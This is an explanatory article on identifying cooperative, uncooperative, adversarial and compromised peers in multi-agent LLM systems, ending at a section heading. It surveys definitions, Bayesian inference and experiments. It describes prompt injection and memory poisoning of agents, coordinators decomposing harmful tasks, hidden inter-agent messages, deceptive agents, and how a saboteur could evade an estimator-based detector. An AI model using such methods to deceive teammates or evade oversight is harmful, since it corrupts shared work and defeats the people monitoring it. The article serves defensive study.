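# How agents in a multi-agent system tell cooperative peers from uncooperative and adversarial ones, and why it matters for task safety

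## What makes an agent cooperative, uncooperative or adversarial

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in pursuit of a goal. Examples include robots and programs that use a large language model to read text, take a step such as calling a tool or sending a message, and read the result. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks a language-model agent into four parts: the model, the agent's internal state, the actions available to it, and a policy, which is the rule that picks an action given the state. A multi-agent system is a set of agents in one environment, where each agent's actions can change what the others achieve.

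An agent in a multi-agent system has to work out whether each peer is working on the same task, putting its own interests first or trying to make the task fail. This matters for safety because agents act on what they receive from one another, such as code, plans and test reports.

Suppose an agent has to change a website's login system. It brings in a planner to split the work into steps, a coder to write the program and a tester to check it. The three have different owners, and the agent has worked with none of them before. In this example the agent is the observer, a term that also covers a monitor acting for it. The other three are peers. A peer is any other agent whose actions or messages can affect the observer's task. Agents already work together across company boundaries using Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets them find one another and hand over work. According to the Agentic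 AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms.

Researchers have studied teams of strangers for well over a decade under the name ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination, such as agreed roles or joint training. The survey lists three assumptions that distinguish the field: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the learning agent cannot change how its teammates work, and all teammates are collaborative. A teammate may have its own aims, but these do not conflict with the common task. In the survey's example, a footballer dribbles when everyone expects a pass. The move may look selfish,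 but the player has seen a chance to score for the team.

The first two conditions hold for the observer in the software task, but the observer can't justifiably assume the third. Researchers were slow to study cases where it may not hold. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) identifies only one earlier work on ad hoc teams with adversaries, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still lists collaborative teammates among the key assumptions.

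### The labels

A cooperative agent tries to advance the shared task, however competent it is. An uncooperative agent pursues its own gain and harms the task only as a side effect. For example, a coding agent whose owner pays for computing time might skip the difficult cases to keep the bill down. An adversarial agent aims to corrupt the task or make it fail, for instance by deliberately leaving a security hole in the login code.

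Faulty and compromised agents can also harm the task, though neither has hostile aims of its own. A faulty agent does harm through error or weakness, and is often a cooperative agent with too little skill. A compromised agent started out cooperative but now acts on an attacker's instructions or on false information. For example, the tester might read a web page with planted instructions and approve everything from then on. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), which classifies suspicious behaviour in the add-on packages that agents load, identifies two ways an attacker can compromise agents, by corrupting an agent's stored memory or by hijacking the communication between agents.

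These labels apply to individual peers, whereas game theorists more often classify whole systems. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides systems into cooperative (objectives align), competitive (objectives conflict) and mixed-motive, and holds that most realistic settings are mixed-motive. If that is right, an observer should expect a fair amount of self-interest from peers that don't intend to harm the task.

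### The same bug from four kinds of coder

Suppose the coder returns a function that accepts expired password-reset links. An uncooperative coder may have left out the expiry check because writing and testing it cost money. An adversarial coder may have left it out to gain unauthorized access. A faulty coder may have misread the specification, and a compromised coder may have copied a poisoned example from its memory. The code could be identical in all four cases.

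Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, in effect built this ambiguity into an experiment. They put errors into a team in two ways. One rewrites an agent's profile, its standing instructions, so that the agent keeps doing its job while slipping in errors that are hard to spot. The other leaves the agent alone and alters its messages on their way to the rest of the team. Either way, the teammates receive a flawed message that seems to come from the coder. Huang and colleagues call both clumsy and malicious agents "faulty". That suits a study of how much damage errors do, but it would not help an observer decide what to do about the coder, because a weak coder needs help or replacement, a selfish one needs different incentives, a compromised one needs the tampering undone, and an adversarial one needs to be removed.

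Honest failure can also look like bad faith. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language-model agents a maze to solve together. Each agent had a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. In one exchange, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row, so true statements about the maze seemed false. An observer who mistook this for lying would have excluded a willing partner. Newer models may be better at mazes, but the same kind of misunderstanding can arise in other tasks.

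### Three formal definitions

Can "adversarial" be defined precisely enough to test for? Three attempts give quite different answers.

In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička draw on economics, law and conflict theory to describe adversarial behaviour as wasteful harm. They cite the political scientist James Fearon's idea that war is inefficient after the fact, since the two sides could have negotiated the same settlement and avoided the losses of fighting. They also cite the economist Gary Becker's observation that a criminal gains less from a crime than society loses.

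To make this exact, let u_A be the utility of agent A, meaning the value A places on an outcome, and let u be the sum of all agents' utilities. An action a* by agent A is adversarial if A had some alternative a for which

u(a*) ≪ u(a) and u_A(a*) ≲ u_A(a).

An action is adversarial if it leaves the group much worse off than the alternative would have and A gains little or nothing by it. An agent with no alternative is never adversarial. Suppose careful work by the coder yields a total of 20, of which 3 goes to the coder, while rushed work yields a total of 10. Rushing is adversarial if it raises the coder's share only to 3.1, but merely self-interested if it raises it to 8. Rehák and colleagues set no numerical threshold, so where to draw the line between 3.1 and 8 is a matter of judgement.

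They call an adversarial action "rational" if it still serves the agent's own interest, as in 3.1, and "irrational" if it does not. The action is intentional if the agent knew that a better alternative existed, whether or not it wanted to do harm. An agent is adversarial if it has ever committed an adversarial action, though the definition can be limited to a particular period or community.

They claim that a fall in the group's total utility implies that some agent behaved adversarially. But their proof covers only cooperative, adversarial and "competitive" actions, where a competitive action serves the agent without lowering the total. It leaves out plain self-interest, and they note that the total can fall when every agent pursues its own utility. So an observer who sees the project going badly cannot conclude that there is an adversary on the team.

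Yang and Parasuraman (2023), in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, drop motive altogether. They give each agent a set of "needs" on five levels: safety, basic operation (energy, for example), capability, teamwork and learning. Let N(ψ, T) be the needs of agent R₁ in situation ψ while it carries out task T, and let N(ψ ∪ R₂, T) be its needs once agent R₂ is present. Then R₂ is

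- an adversary if N(ψ ∪ R₂, T) − N(ψ, T) > 0,
- friendly if the difference is below zero,
- neutral if it is zero.

By this test, an obstacle in a robot's path is an adversary, since avoiding it uses energy. Yang and Parasuraman accept that result and call the obstacle an unintentional adversary, to distinguish it from an enemy that does harm consciously. A well-meaning coder whose work takes longer to repair than it would have taken to write is also an adversary. The test is hard to apply because the observer needs to know how the task would have gone without the peer, but normally sees only how it went with the peer. The test can also misclassify a saboteur as friendly. A saboteur who delivers a lot of good code and one hidden flaw lowers the observer's needs, and so counts as friendly until somebody finds the flaw.

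Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, look at how the other side reacts. Their example is a slot machine with two arms. In every round the machine secretly places a reward behind one arm, and the player wins if it pulls that arm. The machine has a habit, a fixed tendency Q(z) to choose placement z, and it can depart from the habit in response to the player's private strategy. Its actual choice follows

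P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where U(z) is the player's expected payoff from placement z. With β = 0 the machine sticks to its habit and is indifferent. A positive β shifts rewards towards the player, a negative β shifts them away, and a larger number in either direction means a stronger reaction. One parameter therefore runs from fully adversarial to fully friendly.

Ortega and Legg compared four machines that all favoured the second arm 60 to 40 by default. A player who chooses by coin flip wins half the time on average against each. If the player instead pulls one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times, the formula gives a win rate of 50 per cent against the indifferent machine, 72 per cent against the friendly one (β = 1), 28 per cent against the adversarial one (β = −1) and 13 per cent against the very adversarial one (β = −2). What the player can learn about the machine therefore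 depends on how the player behaves. In the software team, an observer who checks files at random leaves a hostile coder no predictable gap to exploit, but for the same reason learns little about the coder's attitude. The observer would learn more by following a fixed routine, though the coder could exploit that more easily.

The definitions part ways on quite ordinary cases.

| What the coder does | Rehák and colleagues | Yang and Parasuraman | Ortega and Legg |
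| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does its best, but costs more in repairs than it contributes | Not adversarial, if it had no better option | Adversary | Indifferent |
| Skips difficult cases to save itself a large bill | Self-interested | Adversary, if the repairs outweigh the help | Indifferent, unless it adapts to the checks |
| Plants flaws where nobody checks, for no gain | Adversarial | Adversary, once the harm shows | Adversarial |
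| Plants the same flaws for a large payment from a rival | Self-interested | Adversary, once the harm shows | Adversarial |

The main disagreement is over whether to classify an agent by its intent or its effect. For Yang and Parasuraman, effect is enough. Rehák and colleagues weigh the effect against the agent's own gain. Oddly, this means a well-paid saboteur doesn't count as an adversary, because the pay is a strong incentive (last row). Ortega and Legg come closer to intent, but they measure how the agent reacts to the observer. A saboteur who follows a fixed plan regardless of what the observer does would therefore count as indifferent, and a shirker who cuts corners only where nobody looks would count as hostile.

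The labels defined earlier are based on an agent's aim, so both saboteurs in the table are adversarial and the shirker is uncooperative. Aim matters because it helps predict how an agent will behave in situations the observer has not yet seen. A weak coder will probably make the same mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, while an adversary may wait for the change that matters most. But nobody can see an aim directly, and sometimes there is not enough evidence to infer it, so it seems sensible that the intent categories in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* include one for insufficient evidence.

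*MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2025) offers a way to rule out intent. Two agents can deliberately help or harm each other only if their goals overlap, meaning that some states of the world matter to both. Two warehouse robots that block each other's path while doing separate work are not adversaries. Overlapping goals don't prove intent, however, and because a hired coder nearly always has some stake in the job, the test will rarely rule out intent in that case.

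### Identification as a problem of inference

If aims are hidden and conduct is visible, identifying a peer means reasoning from conduct back to aims. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, give the standard formal version. Each peer has a type θ, a complete rule of behaviour that takes in the history so far and returns a probability for every possible action. The observer does not know the type. It starts with a list of candidates and a prior P(θ), its degree of belief in each candidate before seeing anything. It then watches a history H of states and actions and computes a posterior, its belief afterwards:

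Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate types. This is Bayes' rule. L(H | θ) is the likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. In the usual version the observer gets it by multiplying together the probabilities that type θ gave to each action the peer actually took. "Cooperative" and "adversarial" are then names for groups of types.

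With only two hypotheses the rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the peer is adversarial divided by its probability if the peer is cooperative. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not help tell the two apart, even if it looks alarming.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 5 in 100 coders on the market are adversarial and the other 95 are cooperative. The share that is adversarial, called the base rate, is 5 per cent, and the prior odds that a coder is adversarial are 5 to 95. Suppose the coder then removes a security check without mentioning it, which an adversarial coder would do 30 per cent of the time and a cooperative one 2 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 2, or 15, so the posterior odds are 75 to 95. The probability that the coder is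 adversarial rises from 5 per cent to about 44 per cent.

But suppose 15 of the 95 cooperative coders are weak, and a weak coder removes the check by mistake as often as an adversary does on purpose. The average chance that a cooperative coder removes the check is then about 6.4 per cent. The likelihood ratio drops below 5, and the posterior probability that the coder is an adversary drops to about 20 per cent. The observer saw the same removal in both versions, but leaving out weak coders in the first more than doubled the posterior.

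Albrecht and colleagues prove that an observer using this kind of updating will eventually predict accurately what a peer will do next, provided the peer's type is fixed, the true type is on the list and the observer rules out no candidate in advance. They also show that the observer can predict a peer accurately without learning its type. For example, two types of peer might both cooperate for as long as the observer does, and differ only in how likely they are to turn hostile for good once the observer defects. An observer who always cooperates will predict both perfectly but never learn which one it is dealing with. A hostile peer can exploit this limitation by copying cooperative conduct.

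### What the observer can see

The likelihoods have to come from some kind of evidence, and access to it is uneven.

- **The task description** states the goal, the roles, the rules and the resource limits. The observer has it in full, and the peers have whatever part the observer gave them.
- **Actions and their results** are visible where they touch shared ground, such as a change to the common code. What the coder does on its owner's computers is not.
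- **Past dealings** are in the observer's own records. For dealings with others it must rely on what those others report.
- **Messages** are visible to sender and receiver, and to anyone who runs the channel between them.
- **Internal model states**, the numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an answer, are open only to someone with access to the running model, usually the owner or the company that hosts it.

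Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately limits what agents can see of each other. Under its principle of "opaque execution", agents work together without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a client in the current version gets the other agent's card (a file that states who the agent is and what it can do), a task identifier, and the task's states, such as "working" or "completed", but not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The card is the agent's own description of itself. A heading in the Agentic AI Foundation's guide reads, "An unsigned agent card is a suggestion", and even a valid signature only confirms who issued the card, not what the agent intends to do.

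Messages pose a similar problem, because an agent can announce one policy while following another. Ružejnikov and Guy consider this among agents that see each other's actions but never each other's rewards. A robot may promise to explore a valuable area so that its rival goes elsewhere, and then not explore it. To help a secret ally, an agent may declare hostility towards it and so mislead a third party. The observer therefore has to compare what a peer announces with what it then does.

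### Labels belong to a task and a time

None of these labels is a fixed property of an agent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents with separate objectives did one another favours without being given any incentive to. Each step followed the rules, but together the steps bypassed the workflow meant to govern them, and some of the favours harmed teams outside the conversation. If the coder lends the tester computing time that another project was waiting for, the coder is a cooperative peer to the observer but a harmful one to that project.

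Labels also go out of date. A tester may be honest until an attacker tampers with its memory, and a coder's incentives may change when its owner signs a contract with a competitor. The standard calculation handles such changes poorly. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a peer that switches at random between two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the observer has seen both actions, neither type could have produced the whole history, so both have a likelihood of zero and the posterior is undefined. They also study a version that adds the action probabilities over time instead of multiplying them. This version can track a peer that switches, but when the candidate types behave too much alike, it may settle on the wrong beliefs even about a peer that never changes.

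## What one misjudged teammate does to a task

An agent can misjudge a peer by accepting one that harms the task or by shutting out one that would have helped. Researchers have mostly measured the first mistake, by planting one bad agent in a team without telling the others.

### One uncooperative agent among four

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that is now a common test bed. Language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, the simulation makes all the catches public, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

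A full lake recovers from a total catch of 50 tons, so four agents can each take 12.5 tons a month indefinitely. Suppose three of them take 10 tons and the fourth takes 25. The lake then starts the second month with 90 tons, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30, which is less than the agents want to catch. The greedy agent ends up with 100 tons at most. If it had taken 10 tons a month like the others, it would have had 120 by the end of the year.

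Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put four agents in GovSim and made one of them uncooperative. They tested six behaviours:

- greedy exploitation: taking more than a fair share
- strategic deception: promising restraint without meaning it
- threat: for example, taking 25 tons every month and vowing to empty the lake if anyone objects
- punishment: harming agents that break a rule, even at a cost to itself
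- first-mover advantage: taking a lot early, so that the others have to make do with what is left
- panic buying: overfishing for fear that the others are about to

The uncooperative agent followed a plan written by a separate language model. Before each run, the model wrote five plans for the chosen behaviour, discarded any that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on payoff, persuasiveness, how hard it was to detect and how closely it matched that behaviour. After each month, the model revised the rest of the plan in response to what the other agents had done.

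The first figure in each table cell is for four cooperative agents, and the second is for groups with one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six behaviours. Overuse is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable level.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (%) | Months survived | Overuse (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 → 20 | 12 → 6.0 | 0 → 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 0 | 12 → 5.2 | 0 → 34.4 |
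| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 → 0 | 10 → 3.5 | 8.3 → 62.9 |
| Mistral Large | 33 → 20 | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24.4 → 31.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 → 0 | 8 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 76.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1.0 | 43.0 → 80.0 |

The damage depended heavily on the agent's behaviour. In the fishing version with GPT-4.1-mini, first-mover and greedy agents emptied the lake almost at once. Agents that made threats or panic-bought took longer, and deceptive agents took longer still. The lake stayed most stable with a punishing agent, because it overfishes only after another agent has. An observer therefore has very little time to react to open greed, but more time to notice deception, which is harder to spot.

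These results probably overstate how much harm ordinary self-interest does. The greedy agent's instructions include depleting the area "as quickly as possible", which makes it closer to adversarial than uncooperative. The other agents also had no way to remove it, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested no countermeasures. Piatti and colleagues ran a milder test, in which a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less, which is presumably harder to do with an agent whose script is updated every month.

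### Weakness that looks like greed

Kulshreshtha and colleagues write in their abstract that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, with no overuse. Their table shows this only for the two GPT models. The other four models overused the resource even when every agent was cooperative. The overuse rate for cooperative Llama 3.3 70B groups was 34.0 per cent, almost the same as the 34.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini groups with an uncooperative member. An observer who knew only the overuse rate could not tell an incompetent group from one with a greedy member.

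Piatti and colleagues had already seen well-meaning groups fail. GPT-4o did best of the models they tested, yet it exhausted the resource in nearly half its runs, and most models never made the resource last the full year. They attribute these failures largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. When they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, the resource lasted significantly longer. Newer models may well manage the lake better, but an agent's owner can still choose a small model to save money.

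The table allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common excessive catches are in groups with an uncooperative member as in cooperative groups. For Mistral Large the ratio is only about 1.3 (31.0 against 24.4 per cent), so one excessive catch is hardly any evidence of an uncooperative member. For Llama 3.3 70B it is about 2.3. Cooperative groups of GPT models never produced an excessive catch, so a single one was enough to show that something was wrong. An observer therefore needs some idea of how competent its peers are before it can interpret their mistakes.

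Even then, it may not know which agent to blame. In a group of four, the uncooperative agent makes only a quarter of the catches, so an overuse rate of 34.4 per cent means that at least one in eight of the other agents' catches was excessive too. Those agents may have been retaliating, or trying to get something before the lake was empty, but in either case one uncooperative agent made cooperative ones look uncooperative.

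### One faulty worker

One faulty agent can harm a team of software agents through bad work. Huang and colleagues planted errors in one agent's output at a time and compared six team designs on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent depending on how the errors were introduced, but still describes them as the most resilient. Performance fell most in coding, by 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in translation. In one linear coding team, the share of problems solved fell from 76.2 to 43.3 per cent. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the size of these drops may differ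 for current models.

Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. Agents usually caught broken syntax but often missed code that ran and did the wrong thing. When a message had too many errors, the other agents sometimes noticed and asked for a correction, which occasionally fixed older bugs as well. In one test case, a comment saying that the bug had been corrected led all six teams to accept faulty code. An adversarial coder could easily add the same kind of comment.

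Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't require identifying the faulty agent. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. With both, the linear coding team recovered to 75.0 per cent.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' ranking of team structures, but in both studies the team that coped best was the one whose decision-maker had a second source to fall back on. When Zhou and colleagues dropped, delayed, truncated or altered messages between agents, flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical ones completed only about 3 per cent. The two studies use these labels differently. Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams had a senior agent that compared several answers to the same question, whereas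 Zhou and colleagues' had a supervisor that relied on a single worker. Zhou and colleagues' flat team was a chain with an extra link that took the worker's findings directly to the agent that made the final decision.

The kind of second source a team needs depends on the threat, however. In Zhou and colleagues' flat team, the extra link carried the same worker's findings by another route. That protects the team if someone tampers with a message on the way, but if the worker itself is hostile, the team needs a second worker.

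Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong. The figure was 76.2 per cent when the fault removed part of a message and left the rest readable. In one run, a verifier accepted a report that lacked three required pieces of evidence. An adversarial peer could leave out evidence on purpose, and its report would look the same to an observer.

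### How the harm spreads

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that testing each agent separately and admitting only those that pass does not make a team safe, because agents that each work as intended can still cause serious harm together. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), for example, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of harmful browser tasks. It completed 10 per cent of them when working alone and 31 per cent as a team of one coordinator and four specialists. The coordinator split each job into clicks and form entries that looked harmless, and the specialists carried them out. Some other ways of dividing the work brought the rate below 10 per cent, so the result depends on the design of the team. The harmful requests came from a user, but a hostile coordinator could split up a job in the same way.

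False claims also spread through ordinary teamwork. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this as an infection. Let sⱼ be the probability that agent j currently relies on a false claim, and let β be the chance that an agent which relies on it passes it on to a given reader in one round. An agent that does not yet believe the claim then adopts it with probability

1 − Π(1 − β · sⱼ),

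where the product runs over all the agents whose messages it reads. For teams in which everyone reads everyone, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. If three teammates all repeat the claim, an agent adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 75 per cent, in a single round. The three may all have got it from the same place, but the repetition still works as if they were separate witnesses.

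In its early stages, a claim spreads if β · ρ > δ, where δ is the rate at which agents abandon the claim and ρ (the spectral radius of the table of who reads whom) measures how densely the team is connected. For four agents who all read one another, ρ is 3 and β · ρ is 1.11, more than 40 times Xie and colleagues' estimate of 0.025 for δ.

Researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions in each of six widely used agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent of them.

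A central coordinator can also stop errors if it checks the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that errors in the agents' working records multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their work, but 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked it. A misjudged coordinator is thus a bigger problem than a misjudged worker, because its errors spread further and the team loses its main check.

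An error in shared memory can persist after the agent that introduced it is gone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a study in which false information planted in one agent persisted and grew as other agents saved their chats and consulted them later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile content in shared files reached 60 to 80 per cent of agents over up to eight handoffs. In the software team, removing a hostile coder would leave its false statement about password rules in the project notes, and the other agents would go on writing code to match it.

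Voting works as a safeguard only if the voters are independent. Suppose three reviewers each approve a flawed change 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority approves it 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure is 10 per cent, the same as for a single reviewer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of such correlated failures, since many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar models. Suppose instead that the reviewers are independent but one is adversarial and always approves. The change then passes if either of the others approves it by mistake, which happens 19 per cent of the time. If the adversary can also persuade one of them, the change passes every time. When agents discuss a question repeatedly, a single agent that never changes its mind can sometimes persuade the whole group.

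Delegation can let an agent's bad message lead to actions that the agent couldn't take itself. The coder in the software team may not be allowed to publish the website, but if it convinces the tester that the code is ready, the tester will publish it using its own permissions. In two of the team designs that Huang and colleagues studied, errors from an agent that handed out tasks did more harm than errors from one that carried them out, partly because the agent carrying them out was meant to follow instructions. Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully solve this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions, gives a guarantee for a single agent that no longer holds once one agent calls another as a tool.

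By the time anyone notices the harm, several honest agents may be repeating the same false claim or acting on it. Schroeder de Witt points out that existing methods for assigning credit or blame among agents assume that the agents are honest and share a goal. A saboteur can defeat these methods by disguising its contribution. Identifying a hostile peer before its work spreads is therefore much easier than tracing the damage back to it afterwards.

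### Shutting out a peer that would have helped

Accepting the wrong peer can do a lot of damage, but excluding every peer that looks suspicious also removes cooperative ones and can still miss adversaries. In the earlier example of the coder, suppose that 50 of 1,000 coders are adversarial, 150 are well-meaning but weak, and 800 are cooperative and competent. Adversarial and weak coders each remove a security check 30 per cent of the time, and competent ones 2 per cent of the time. An observer who excludes every coder that removes a check will exclude 15 adversaries and 61 cooperative coders, 45 of them weak, and will keep the 35 adversaries that didn't remove one.

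The harm done by wrongly excluding a peer depends on whether anyone else can do its work. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues offer a rough analogue, because some of them deleted a good worker's final report before it reached the rest of the team. On a set of website administration tasks, they looked at runs that succeeded when nothing went wrong. Without the report, sequential and hierarchical teams failed all of these runs, while flat teams, which had a second route for the same findings, still succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent. An observer that deliberately excludes a peer is in a better position than these teams, since it knows what is missing and can look for a replacement. But if there is no replacement, excluding the only competent coder stops the project, as sabotage would.

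A wrong accusation can also start a conflict. In one sample punishment plan from Kulshreshtha and colleagues, once anyone takes more than 8 units in a month, the agent takes 40 every month from then on. But four agents can safely take 12.5 each from a full lake, and agents in the perfectly stable GPT groups averaged 10. The agent would therefore treat a sustainable catch as a violation and ruin the resource in response. Weaker models overfish by mistake, so even a sensible limit would probably trigger the punishment early in their groups.

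General suspicion also does harm, even if the observer excludes nobody. Schroeder de Witt argues that if agents have to treat every teammate as a possible secret enemy, their best response may be to stop cooperating. Blanket precautions can also reduce how much a team gets done. In one of his case studies, researchers reworded everything that the agents in a software-writing team sent to one another, to stop them from hiding secret messages in their text. The team fully completed 15 of 50 game-programming tasks without rewording but only 4 or 3 with it, depending on the method, and some hidden channels survived.

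Narrower precautions can reduce cooperation much less. In another of his case studies, an attacker tries to cause an explosion in a simulated chemistry lab with seven agents by planting instructions that spread from agent to agent. Researchers gave the agents a false memory of having refused a malicious request. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent, and to 90.0 per cent when the agents also remembered warning the others. They still accepted unusual but harmless requests about 87 per cent of the time, the same as before. The memory made them wary of only one kind of message, which may be why they remained so cooperative.

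## Checking a peer's conduct against the task description

The observer has the task description before any work starts, so it can use the description to check a peer it knows nothing else about. For the coder in the login example, the description might include the following.

| Part of the description | In the login task | A possible departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Users can reset a password with a link that works for one hour | The code accepts old links |
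| Role | The coder writes the function and the tester checks it | The coder marks its own work as tested |
| Permitted actions | The coder may change the login files | The coder edits the payment settings |
| Expected cost | About two hours of computing time | The coder finishes in ten minutes |
| Order of steps | Write, test, review, publish | The coder publishes before the review |

To check a peer's conduct, the observer works out what a cooperative agent in the peer's role would do, watches what the peer does, measures the difference, and then either asks for an explanation or becomes more suspicious.

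A departure from the task description matters more when cooperative peers rarely make it. Suppose cooperative coders finish in ten minutes one time in five, because they can reuse old code, and adversarial coders do so two times in five. The likelihood ratio is only 2, so it makes sense to ask the coder how it finished so quickly. If cooperative coders publish before the review one time in 100 and adversarial coders do so one time in five, the ratio is 20, and the observer has good reason to stop the release while it asks.

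An agent can do poor work and still be on task. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not somebody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can meet all three conditions. A weak coder's actions would therefore often count as aligned, provided its mistakes do no damage.

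### Predicting which task a teammate will choose

Shafipour Yourdshahi and Fallah (2021), in *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary*, turned this kind of check into an algorithm called OEATA-A (On-line Estimators for Ad-hoc Task Allocation with Adversary). They tested it on simulated robots that collect boxes from a grid. Nobody assigns the boxes, and some are too heavy for one robot. The team has one learning robot (the observer), five ordinary robots that follow fixed rules, and one adversary that hinders the team.

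The observer knows that an ordinary robot might follow one of two rules, going for either the furthest or the heaviest box it can see and lift. The observer doesn't know which rule each teammate uses, how much it can lift, or how far and how wide it can see. It therefore keeps a set of estimators for each teammate. An estimator is a guess at these unknowns, together with the box the teammate would choose next if the guess were right. The observer keeps 100 estimators per rule for each of its six teammates, or 1,200 in all.

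1. **Initialisation.** The observer fills the estimators with random values, predicts a box from each and sets their success counts to zero.
2. **Evaluation.** When a teammate completes a box, the observer compares that box with the predictions. A correct estimator gains a success, and the observer stores its values. A wrong one loses a success, and the observer discards it after too many failures in a row.
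3. **Generation.** The observer replaces the discarded estimators, partly with random values and partly with new combinations of the stored ones. A new estimator has to fit at least one of the teammate's past choices.
4. **Estimation.** For each teammate, the observer adds up the positive success counts under each rule. The probability of a rule is its share of the total. If the teammate's suspicion counter is above zero, however, the observer treats it as the adversary.
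5. **Revision.** Whenever anyone completes a box, the observer updates the estimators that had predicted that box for another teammate, since the box is gone. It then adds up the success counts of each teammate's estimators. If the sum is zero, it raises that teammate's suspicion counter by one.

The observer thus suspects a teammate when no estimator has predicted that teammate's choices. In the experiments, the error in finding the adversary fell as the number of boxes rose and was significantly lower than with an older method based on random sampling. Shafipour Yourdshahi and Fallah conclude that the error converged to zero, but the scales on their error plots stop at around 0.3.

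In *It Is Among Us*, do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues (2024) object that OEATA-A often mistakes idle or less capable agents for adversaries. Their own method later did better. The mistakes come from the suspicion rule, because the estimators have had nothing to predict correctly about a teammate that has completed nothing, whether it is a saboteur, a weak robot or one still on its way to a distant box. Taken literally, the rule would flag every teammate that has not yet finished a box as soon as another robot finishes one, and the published procedure has no step that lowers the counter again.

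OEATA-A also updates the observer's estimate only when a robot completes a task, which here means collecting a box. Until that happens, an adversary can stand in front of a box in full view without changing the estimate. If it blocked every box, it would never raise its own counter. It could also complete a few predictable tasks to build up successes and do damage between them. These gaps would matter more in software work, where one task may take hours or days.

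### Comparing teammates with the joint plan

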